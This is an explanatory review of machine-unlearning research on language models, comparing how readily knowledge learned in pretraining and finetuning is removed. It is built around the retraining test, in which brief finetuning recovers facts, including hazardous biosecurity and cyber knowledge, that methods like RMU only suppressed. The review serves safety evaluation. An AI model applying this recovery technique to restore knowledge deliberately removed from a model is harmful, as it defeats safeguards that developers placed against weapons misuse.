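# Why knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove from a language model than knowledge from finetuning

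## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of general text, much of it from the web. In finetuning, training continues on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a set of questions and answers on one subject. The model learns facts in both stages, and people later want to remove some of them, such as private details or information that would help somebody make a weapon. Machine unlearning is the set of methods for changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

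Unlearning works much better on some facts than on others. If a researcher finetunes a model on the biography of an invented person and then applies an unlearning method, the biography may disappear almost entirely. If the same method is applied to the year of a well-known historical event, it will often stop the model from giving the year but leave that information in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. A little further training then lets the model give the year again. Deeb and Roger (2024) found this contrast between invented birthdays and real twentieth-century events with two of the three methods they tried in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

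The biography came from finetuning and the year from pretraining, but provenance, meaning the training stage and data from which the model learned a fact, may not be the only reason for the difference. A famous date also differs from an invented biography in how often it appeared in training, how much else it is connected to, and how recently the model was trained on it. To separate these factors, we first need to define what counts as knowing a fact and what counts as losing it.

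### Learning a fact and knowing it

Pretraining uses far more data than finetuning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts pretraining corpora at trillions of tokens. Its finetuning set has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors, and the model is trained on the set five times. If we guess 100 tokens per pair, that makes two million tokens of training, or one millionth of a two-trillion-token corpus. The finetuning stages in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) are similar in size, with 4,500 examples to imitate safety training and 8,000 for mathematical reasoning, each used twice. Commercial finetuning can be much larger, but experiments on unlearning mostly use sets like these. Models still learn from such small sets. Finetuning on the fictitious authors raised Llama-2-7B's overlap with the reference answers from 0.36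 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Language models don't store facts in a list. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can find an item in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. People usually test whether a model knows something by asking it and checking the answer. This test is crude because the result depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks tokens from the model's predictions, and a right answer may be a lucky guess.

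Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge more carefully in *Inside-Out*. They collect the correct answers to a question and plausible wrong ones, use the model to score each answer, and calculate the fraction of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two wordings of the right city and five wrong cities make ten pairs, and a model that orders eight of them correctly gets 0.8 for that question. The score for a fact is the average over paraphrases of the question, and a score of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

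A model's knowledge can be scored using the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or using a simple classifier that reads its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while making a prediction. Across about 1,700 questions and three open models, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. So even before anyone tries to remove knowledge from a model, it can hold a fact that it practically never states, and checking only its answers would miss that fact.

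### The main unlearning methods

Most unlearning methods are themselves a kind of finetuning. They need a forget set, the examples whose knowledge the model should lose, and usually a retain set, examples whose knowledge it should keep. Write F and R for these sets and θ for the weights. For a question q with an answer a of |a| tokens, Maini and colleagues define the loss as

ℓ(q, a; θ) = −(1/|a|) · Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

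where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Let L(S, θ) stand for the average of ℓ over a set S. Ordinary training lowers L. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA(θ) = −L(F, θ)

Gradient difference does this while also lowering the loss on the retain set:

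L_GD(θ) = −L(F, θ) + α · L(R, θ)

The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain set. Maini and colleagues use α = 1. When α = 0, the formula reduces to gradient ascent.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that both methods are meant to run training roughly in reverse. This may come fairly close to undoing a short, recent finetuning run. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that this makes the methods look better on finetuned knowledge than they would on other knowledge. The methods resemble a reversal of pretraining less closely, because the forget set is at best a small sample of the text from which the model learned the fact.

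Gradient ascent has a well-known defect. Its push on an answer does not fade once the answer has become improbable, so the weights keep drifting, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent this. It treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred responses and minimises

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + (p_θ(a|q) / p_ref(a|q))^β)

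Here p_ref is the probability that the model gave the answer before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. As the answer becomes much less likely than before, the ratio and the push both go to zero. With β close to zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On the fictitious authors, NPO gave reasonable results with half of the data in the forget set, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

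Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations rather than its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, at first under the name CUT. In its current form, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those on retain-set text near their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that disturbing the activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens, so that it answers wrongly or in nonsense. With the early version, Li and colleagues cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four-option biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test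 of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though the model also lost a lot of ordinary virology knowledge.

That loss is an example of retention cost, the loss of other knowledge that comes with forgetting the target. It tends to be greatest for knowledge close to the target. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) applied gradient ascent on encyclopedia passages to an 8-billion-parameter model and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In one set of runs, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Gradient ascent uses no retain set to protect other knowledge. The gentler methods in the paper did much less damage, but the effect still shrank with distance from the target.

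### Suppression and removal

Removing a fact from a language model means that the model's weights no longer carry information about it. If the model stops giving the fact but someone could still recover it from the weights, the fact is only suppressed. The distinction matters most when other people can finetune or download the model, since they can then try to undo the developer's changes.

Under the traditional standard for removal, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a new model trained from scratch on the same data minus the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. It classifies gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, and RMU as obfuscating internal representations. The survey *SoK* (2025) instead counts gradient ascent among the methods that aim at removal, because it changes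 the weights. Both descriptions seem fair, since *SoK* goes by what the method aims at and *Position* by what it guarantees. Neither shows how much of a given fact is left after a given run.

The traditional standard is also hard to apply to pretrained facts. Retraining a large model without the unwanted examples costs too much, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors usually cannot access the training data. The standard also concerns training examples, while the request is usually to remove a fact. A model may have learned one fact from many texts, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding all of them to searching for a needle in a haystack. If a few remain in the training data, the retrained model will know the fact too.

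Deeb and Roger state a criterion in terms of the fact itself. Their example is the question whether the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) was 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a world that differs from ours only in that the right answer is 1949, so that the training text says 1949 as well. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. They may differ by chance, since training involves randomness, but not because of the answer. In symbols, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after training, and let U(θ) be the weights after the unlearning process U. Removal is complete if and only if

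I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The quantity I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two years are equally likely, it lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, someone with the weights after unlearning and unlimited skill at reading them could guess the year no better than by tossing a coin.

This requires more than stopping the model from stating the fact. Suppose gradient ascent lowers the probability of "1948" to one in a million and leaves the probability of "1949" unchanged. The model will almost never say 1948, but anyone who compares the two probabilities can tell which year the developer suppressed, so the mutual information is close to one bit.

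The criterion makes sense only for answers that nobody can guess from general knowledge. Anyone with a rough idea of modern history can tell that the WHO was not founded in the Middle Ages, and an unlearning method should not have to change that. Nobody can compute the quantity directly for a real model, because that would take many pretraining runs in worlds with different facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model.

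### The retraining test

Their attack, the retraining test, works as follows.

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another, so that knowing all but one of them is no help in guessing the last.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a set T, which the attacker may see, and a set V, which the attacker may not.
4. Train the unlearned model on T, and measure its accuracy on V.

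Nothing in T reveals an answer in V, but the unlearning method treated both sets alike. If it only gave the model a general tendency to withhold or garble such answers, training on T should break that tendency and recover the facts in V as well as those in T. Training on T would not recover the facts in V if the method had removed them from the weights.

Deeb and Roger used 157 facts in V and 628 in T. They unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, so that a method could not do well just by making the model fail in one format. They also tried a range of learning rates and kept the most successful one, as a determined attacker would.

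They report the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can change its score too. In a hypothetical example, the original model answers 80% of the questions in V correctly after retraining on T. The unlearned model answers 30% correctly before retraining and 72% after. Its recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%, so most of the knowledge was still there. If retraining had raised its score only to 32%, the recovery rate would be 40%. A model with none of the knowledge left would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, which gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31%.

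A high recovery rate is good evidence of suppression if the facts are independent, but dependence between them can go unnoticed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious TOFU authors and tested it on questions about the others. The model predated the dataset, so it had no knowledge to recover. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, because something in the questions gave the answers away. The researchers also found that retraining tends to need fewer examples when its format matches the one used for unlearning, so two tests of the same model can disagree. Deeb and Roger checked for the first problem in their dataset of invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after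 training on T, not far above chance.

A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because failure to recover a fact does not prove that it is gone. Complete removal would have to withstand every possible attack, and the test tries only one. If a method hid each fact in its own part of the network, undoing the concealment for T might not undo it for V. Deeb and Roger built a case in which facts were hidden rather than removed. They taught a model invented birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be present. They used other invented birthdays as the retain set, to force the model to hide particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and the retraining test quickly brought it back up to 83%. The test can therefore expose hidden finetuned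 facts, at least in this artificial case, which makes a low recovery rate on such facts elsewhere somewhat stronger evidence that they were removed.

### Two types of benchmark

Researchers compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of facts and test questions. Su and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In some, such as TOFU, researchers first finetune a model on some material and then remove part of that material from the model. In others, such as WMDP and RWKU, they directly target knowledge already in the pretrained model.

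TOFU shows the advantages of testing removal on knowledge added by finetuning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the 200 authors, so they know that the model learned about them from finetuning. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. They also finetune a second copy of the base model on only the remaining authors, to show how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forget set. This takes one more short finetuning run, whereas the equivalent for a pretrained fact would mean repeating pretraining. Using made-up people also avoids privacy problems, as *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) notes when it calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

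*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes finetuning followed by targeted unlearning as the standard procedure in most studies. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and six of them test the deletion of finetuned knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), one of the other two, argues that real deletion requests may concern what a model learned in pretraining, and that deleting this may be a different technical problem.

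WMDP and RWKU test the removal of knowledge that people might actually want removed. WMDP uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. RWKU targets 200 famous people with 13,131 test items, all built from questions that an existing model could already answer. RWKU has no forget set, so the researchers had the model write its own texts about each person and ran the unlearning methods on those. Neither benchmark has a reference model that never learned the material. Yoon and colleagues conclude that scores on these benchmarks measure how well a method suppresses knowledge, but cannot show that it matches retraining.

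It would be a mistake to compare scores across the two types and charge the gap to the training stage. The people in RWKU are there because their Wikipedia pages draw the most readers, and the web is full of text about them. Each TOFU author exists in 20 question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues chose that extreme on purpose, since they expect deletion requests to come from people who appear in very few documents, and they thought such people should be easier to forget. The benchmarks therefore differ in fame as well as in provenance. Several explanations for the gap remain open, and more than one may be right:

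- Repetition: pretraining text states a well-known fact many times and in many wordings, and a small finetuning set does so far less.
- Redundancy: the model can produce the fact from several places in the network, or derive it from other facts, so blocking one route leaves the others.
- Entanglement: the weights that carry a pretrained fact also carry other knowledge, so changing them harms both.
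- Recency: finetuning came last, and little or no later training has built on what it changed.
- Artefacts of testing: the questions, their format or the retraining data make one kind of fact look more thoroughly forgotten than it is, or less.

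## Experiments that remove pretrained and finetuned facts under similar conditions

Scores on separate benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the training stage, so it is better to apply the same unlearning methods to pretrained and finetuned facts in one model and measure both in the same way. The first two papers to do this appeared in 2024 and used text-only models, and several more comparisons followed in 2025 and 2026. Most conclude that finetuned knowledge is easier to unlearn, though they don't all mean the same thing by "easier". Only one tested whether the facts were still in the weights after unlearning.

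### Whether the facts come back after retraining

Deeb and Roger ran the retraining test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of pretrained facts: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from a broad exam-style test called MMLU, and part of WMDP. The finetuned facts were invented birthdays, each pairing a random name with a random year.

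The test only works if the facts are independent. For MMLU, the researchers sorted the subjects into ten categories with little overlap and kept each category whole when they divided the questions. For WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and computer security.

The researchers compared gradient difference, RMU and a simpler method that trains the model on false statements. For example, one of the real events is Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975, and the simpler method trains the model on sentences that date it to 1971, 1973 and 1978. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

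The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three pretrained sets with all three methods. For the birthdays, it was below 35% with gradient difference and with false statements, but still high with RMU.

A recovery rate below 35% is about the lowest this test can produce. The rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by another accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so the unlearned model must have answered fewer than 35% of the held-out birthday questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered up to 31.2% correctly, and the margin of error is as large as 5.5 percentage points. Judged by the retraining test, these two methods removed the birthdays.

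The pretrained facts often survived even when unlearning was allowed to damage the model's other knowledge, so protecting that knowledge was probably not the only reason they survived. When the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still recovered most of the event years. Retraining also often recovered the pretrained facts when the loss included no retain set.

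Provenance alone does not easily explain RMU's result on the birthdays. The model learned these facts in finetuning, but it still recovered them after retraining. One possible reason is that RMU disturbs the activations on forget-set text and doesn't train directly on the answers, so it may leave a fact stored whatever its origin. If so, finetuned facts are easier to remove only with methods that train directly on the answers.

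The layer experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. Deeb and Roger taught birthdays in the first half of the network and used gradient difference on only the second half, and retraining brought most of the birthdays back. So a finetuned fact can be suppressed rather than removed too, if unlearning never changes the weights that hold it. When gradient difference could change every layer, the birthdays did not come back, which suggests that it normally changes the weights that finetuning changed.

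The artificial case was hard to produce, though. The researchers had to search widely for workable settings, apply the loss only to the digits of the year, and repeat the run several times before unlearning succeeded. Retraining then worked without repeated attempts. It is unclear how often facts end up hidden this way when no one hides them deliberately.

The main result also calls for some caution because it appeared only after a correction to the data. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the birthdays as well, so finetuned and pretrained facts showed no contrast. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few names had mistakenly been included more than once with different birthdays. Once Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays unlearned with gradient difference or false statements.

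The corrected dataset is the better test, since a name with two birthdays has no single right answer. But the correction note doesn't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference, and the whole contrast depends on this one finetuned dataset. Deeb and Roger say more work is needed to find out how easily finetuned information can be removed in general. They suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they did not test this explanation. Random birthdays also differ from real events because they have no connection to anything else the model has learned.

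### What the model loses along with the target

The other 2024 comparison looked at collateral damage. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to remove everything a model knew about one person at a time. They used the base version of Llama 2 7B, with 20 celebrities for the pretrained case and 20 of the fictitious TOFU authors for the finetuned case. Each person had 20 question-answer pairs, which controls for the size of the forget set. Several later comparisons lack this control. For the celebrities, they wrote the pairs from Wikipedia with ChatGPT's help and kept only those that the model answered correctly.

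The experiments used five methods. Three were gradient ascent, gradient difference, and NPO with a retain set. The fourth, KL minimisation, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The fifth, preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

Ma and colleagues conclude that finetuned entities are more vulnerable to unlearning. This conclusion concerns damage to the authors the model was supposed to remember, not how thoroughly it forgot the targeted ones. With gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation, unlearning one invented author damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than it damaged general knowledge. When the target was a celebrity, knowledge of other people and general knowledge declined together.

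The paper's main experiments, on the chat version of the same model, show how large this damage can be. After preference optimisation on one invented author, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers for other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.08, although the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.72, down from 0.99. On ordinary trivia questions, the overlap rose from 0.86 to 0.92.

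The model seems to have mostly learned to refuse questions of a certain type. All the TOFU questions come from one small dataset with a distinctive style, and the model learned them together, so a refusal taught on 20 of them can easily spread to the rest. Questions about celebrities don't share a distinctive style in this way. Part of the finetuned facts' vulnerability may therefore come from how the finetuning set was written, in which case it would shrink if the invented facts were as varied as real ones.

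*PULSE* (2025) found a different kind of damage, and much more of it. The experiments used LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which handles both images and text. To test the removal of finetuned knowledge, *PULSE* taught the model about 100 fictional people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. To test the removal of pretrained knowledge, *PULSE* made the model unlearn 20 celebrities. There were ten questions about each person, half of them with a photograph. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO.

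Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after unlearning the fictional people, but more than 90% after unlearning the celebrities.

A loss of 90% means that the model was practically unusable. Before concluding that this is the price of removing pretrained knowledge, it is worth looking at how the two runs differed:

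- The fictional forget set had 50 people and the celebrity set had 20.
- The celebrities were the ones the model knew best, 45 out of 153, of whom 20 went into the forget set and 25 into the retain set.
- The paper states that the fictional runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small added set of weights instead of all the model's weights. It doesn't state this for the celebrity run.

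The choice of which weights to train could account for some of the gap between celebrities and fictional people. In a separate comparison in the same paper, gradient ascent on the language model alone lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8. The score fell only to 71.1 when gradient ascent could also change the component that connects images to the language model.

*PULSE* also shows that unlearning finetuned knowledge can ruin a model. When the model unlearned the 50 fictional people in five batches of ten instead of all at once, it had lost almost all its general ability after the fifth batch. These were the same people, learned at the same stage, so the collapse must have come from the way the unlearning was done. A 90% loss therefore isn't a distinctive sign of pretrained knowledge, and a fair comparison would have to measure the damage from each run at the same level of forgetting.

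Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) provide some additional evidence in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, though they did not design the study to compare pretrained and finetuned facts. They tested several unlearning methods in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 real people and on 20 TOFU authors whom they had taught to the models by finetuning. For each run, they measured how many previously known facts about other people the model could still complete, and its average score on seven general benchmarks.

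| Model and method | People unlearned | Facts about others still known | Drop in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gradient ascent | Real | 12.4% | 17.2 points |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | Invented | 67.9% | 2.6 points |
| Mistral, NPO | Real | 31.4% | 5.1 points |
| Mistral, NPO | Invented | 61.3% | 0.2 points |
| Llama, gradient ascent | Real | 20.6% | 14.6 points |
| Llama, gradient ascent | Invented | 4.1% | 9.0 points |
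| Llama, NPO | Real | 61.1% | 4.9 points |
| Llama, NPO | Invented | 17.4% | 2.7 points |

Removing facts about a real person damages knowledge about other people more than removing facts about an invented person does in Mistral, but less in Llama. The Llama result agrees with what Ma and colleagues saw in an older Llama model. General ability falls further for real people in all four pairs, as in *PULSE*, though by much less.

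Even this consistent result has another possible explanation. The forget set for a real person was text from Wikipedia, while for an invented author it was 20 short answers. If the Wikipedia text was longer and more varied, gradient ascent on it would have made more ordinary language less probable, which alone could lower general scores.

Yamashita and colleagues also proposed a method that has the model write down what it knows about a person and then trains it to unlearn those statements. Combined with gradient ascent, it brought accuracy on the targets to zero for both real and invented people. General scores fell by 3.1 points in Mistral and 2.5 in Llama for real people, against 1.1 and 0.3 for invented ones. The gap is around two points in each model, compared with the 14.6 that gradient ascent alone produced in Mistral. So most of the extra drop in Mistral's general scores for real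 people depended on the method and the text it used. The researchers didn't try to recover the facts afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretrained facts can actually be removed with so little damage.

### Finetuning a model on facts it already knows

In all of these experiments, the pretrained facts differ from the finetuned ones. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, kept the facts the same and changed the model's training. They built a benchmark called DUET from Wikidata, a public database, and kept 28,600 question-answer pairs whose questions Llama 3.1 8B could already answer, at least approximately. They then ran unlearning on both the released model and a version they had first finetuned on all 28,600 pairs.

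Borisiuk and colleagues accurately describe this as a comparison of pretrained and finetuned models. The experiment tests whether an extra round of finetuning on facts a model already knows makes them easier to unlearn. It does not compare facts with different origins, because both models had learned the facts in pretraining.

It also compares rare facts with popular ones, measuring popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for the things each fact mentions. The capital of Poland scores 2,435 and the founder of the company Welch's scores 44. The main unlearning runs targeted either the 482 most popular or the 482 least popular facts about cities.

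The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had another language model judge whether each answer was factually correct. Each cell in the table below gives ROUGE-L first and judged accuracy second, for the facts the model was supposed to forget.

| Facts | Model | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
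|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Released | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| Rare | Finetuned | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| Popular | Released | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.79 |
| Popular | Finetuned | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.36 / 0.28 |

Extra finetuning made little difference to how much the model forgot rare facts, as judged accuracy on them fell by 0.20 to 0.27 in both models. It did help the model retain other facts. On 500 other city facts, judged accuracy fell by at most 0.03 in the finetuned model and by 0.09 to 0.17 in the released one.

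The contrast is much larger for popular facts, where the finetuned model lost about 0.6 in judged accuracy and the released model only about 0.1. But here the finetuned model also lost more accuracy on the other city facts, which it was meant to keep. It lost between 0.18 and 0.31 on these, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for the released model. All these runs used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the same steps seem to have affected the finetuned model more strongly on both targets and non-targets. The results for popular facts at this learning rate therefore don't match Borisiuk and colleagues' summary of 10–50% better retention after finetuning.

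For popular facts in the released model, ROUGE-L rose from 0.77 to about 0.92 after unlearning, while judged accuracy fell from 0.92 to about 0.80 in the same runs. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the rise in ROUGE-L as the model relearning the facts, as if the unlearning signal were more training on familiar material. The fall in accuracy doesn't support this. A model can also score higher on ROUGE-L just by changing the form of its answers, for example by giving only the name of a city where it used to write a sentence. That seems a likelier explanation than relearning, but confirming it would require examining the answers.

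The judge isn't fully reliable either. Before unlearning, the finetuned model reproduced the reference answers for rare facts almost word for word, with a ROUGE-L of 0.99, but the judge marked nearly a quarter of them wrong. Small differences in judged accuracy therefore probably don't mean much, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.26 on popular facts is too big to dismiss as judge error.

After finetuning and unlearning, the model was far less accurate than the released model had been, either before or after its own unlearning. If finetuning had only added a second, removable copy of each fact, unlearning that copy should have left the model about as accurate as it was before finetuning. So knowledge from pretraining can become easier to suppress after the model is finetuned on the same facts. The retraining test could show whether the original knowledge was still in the weights, but Borisiuk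 and colleagues measured only the model's answers.

The result also depends on the finetuning method. The models in the table used LoRA for both finetuning and unlearning. In an appendix, Borisiuk and colleagues repeat the experiment after finetuning all the model's weights, still using LoRA for unlearning. At the same learning rate, NPO lowered ROUGE-L on popular facts only from 0.998 to 0.997, compared with a drop to 0.36 after LoRA finetuning. For rare facts, none of the three methods brought ROUGE-L below 0.98, so the fully finetuned model forgot less than the released one.

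Doubling the learning rate produced forgetting in most cases, with NPO reaching 0.21 on popular facts and 0.31 on rare ones. When the task mixed subjects from many domains, however, the original learning rate was enough to destroy the fully finetuned model's answers, leaving its ROUGE-L between 0 and 0.14. The paper concludes that LoRA finetuning is the more stable choice, which is reasonable as practical advice. But the difference between the two procedures complicates the question of provenance, because both teach the same facts at the same stage, yet one makes the facts easier to unlearn and the other makes them harder to unlearn or causes the model to break.

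Changing the model has a similar effect. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved much like Llama, but in Gemma 7B, gradient difference cut judged accuracy on popular facts from 0.56 to 0.21 in the released model and only from 0.91 to 0.89 in the finetuned one. NPO barely affected judged accuracy in either. The extra finetuning therefore made popular facts in Gemma clearly harder to remove with gradient difference, and no easier to remove with NPO.

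Throughout the main Llama experiments, scores on two broad tests of general ability changed by no more than 3%, whether or not the model had the extra finetuning. So targeting pretrained facts doesn't have to cause the kind of collapse seen in *PULSE*, at least when the runs are mild enough to leave most popular facts in place.

### How quickly the model stops answering

GEMMU, a benchmark by Chew and colleagues for models that handle images and text, provides the most closely matched comparison of real and invented things. It includes real faces and landmarks, along with 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks that have generated pictures and made-up details such as a completion date. The researchers taught the invented examples to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by finetuning, and used LoRA for both finetuning and unlearning.

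The researchers ran NPO with the same settings on each set and tracked accuracy during unlearning. Accuracy on the invented people and landmarks dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the forget set), while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. This happened in both models and for both faces and landmarks, so the difference is less likely to come from the peculiarities of a single dataset.

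Chew and colleagues attribute the difference to real facts being entangled with other useful knowledge. They also argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must damage knowledge the model should keep. The experiment measures only speed, which could differ for other reasons. For example, a famous landmark appears in many more of the model's training pictures and texts than an invented one.

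Chew and colleagues use the same settings for both kinds of knowledge, although elsewhere in the paper they criticise other benchmarks for giving every unlearning method the same settings. They show that RMU clearly beats KL minimisation at one learning rate and loses badly at a rate five times higher. Their own experiment compares two kinds of knowledge under one method, so identical settings are a reasonable way to measure how quickly each is removed. But identical settings can't show what would happen if each kind had settings that suited it, and a decline that is slow at one learning rate might be fast at another.

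The choice of NPO also affects this comparison. In the paper's main results, which cover only real-world knowledge, NPO ranks last of nine methods on both models. On LLaVA, it reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images only from 74.9% to 72.1%. Gradient difference reduced it to 4.3%, so a suitable method can quickly stop a model from answering questions about real things, though accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 72.3% to 48.5%. When Chew and colleagues averaged over eight methods, invented knowledge still declined faster, but the gap was smaller, which they attribute to some methods hardly working and others breaking the model altogether.

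The speed comparison used questions with pictures, which a model can fail either because it has lost the facts about a landmark or because it no longer recognises the landmark in the picture. After RMU, Qwen3-VL answered only 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions with images correctly, but 83.9% when the question gave the name in words. The model still had the facts but had lost the link between them and the picture. Some of the rapid collapse for invented people could likewise be the loss of a newly learned link between a face and a name. *PULSE* found that questions with images were easier to unlearn than questions in text, and it raises the same doubt about its own results.

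### What none of the comparisons holds fixed

Across these experiments, which used common gradient-based methods on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, researchers could often find a setting in which a model unlearns recently finetuned knowledge faster, more completely or with less damage to general ability than pretrained knowledge. The results are least consistent on damage to closely related knowledge. Only Deeb and Roger have shown the difference when knowledge is removed rather than suppressed, and they showed it for one finetuned dataset and two of their three methods.

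None of the comparisons isolates the effect of learning a fact in pretraining rather than finetuning. The experiments with invented people, landmarks and birthdays use different facts for the two stages. The pretrained facts appeared many more times during training, in more varied text, and have far more connections to other things the model knows. Borisiuk and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same facts throughout, but the model first learned all of them in pretraining.

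These experiments only partly control for how well the model knew each fact before unlearning. Ma and colleagues and *PULSE* chose celebrities the model could answer questions about, which ensures that it knew something about them but not that it knew every fact equally well. A model can answer correctly with 60% confidence or with 99%, and finetuning on a small set of questions tends to produce near-perfect recall of those exact answers. If unlearning stops after a fixed number of steps, these initial differences could affect how much the model appears to forget.

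Recency is another uncontrolled factor. In the comparisons of real and invented facts, the finetuned material was the last thing the model learned before unlearning, so it may have been easy to remove because it was recent. Some evidence suggests instead that recent material is harder to remove. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* put models through the same four finetuning stages but varied the position of the one to be unlearned. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when that stage came last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the average log-probability of the targeted responses fell by 2.9 when they were learned last, and by 7.2 to 14.9 when other stages followed.

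The targeted responses in that experiment were refusals of unsafe requests, so the result may not carry over to facts. The experiment also compares only finetuning stages, not pretraining. Still, it counts against the idea that whatever a model learned last is the easiest to remove, and it shows that the order of training can change the outcome even within finetuning.

Researchers could settle the matter by inventing a set of facts, assigning them at random to pretraining or finetuning, and presenting them in the same texts the same number of times. Ideally, they would follow the finetuning with some unrelated training so that neither group was recently learned. They would then unlearn both groups and run the retraining test. At a realistic scale, this requires paying for a pretraining run. A much cheaper option is to use only finetuning and vary one factor at a time, starting with how often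 the model sees each fact.

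## Experiments that vary how often and in what form a fact is taught

If repetition makes facts hard to unlearn, the effect should also appear among facts learned in a single training stage. Researchers have tested this by controlling how often a model sees invented facts, and by counting how often real facts occur in a pretraining corpus. Both approaches suggest that repetition matters. Extra paraphrases, however, can make unlearning harder or easier depending on which facts get them.

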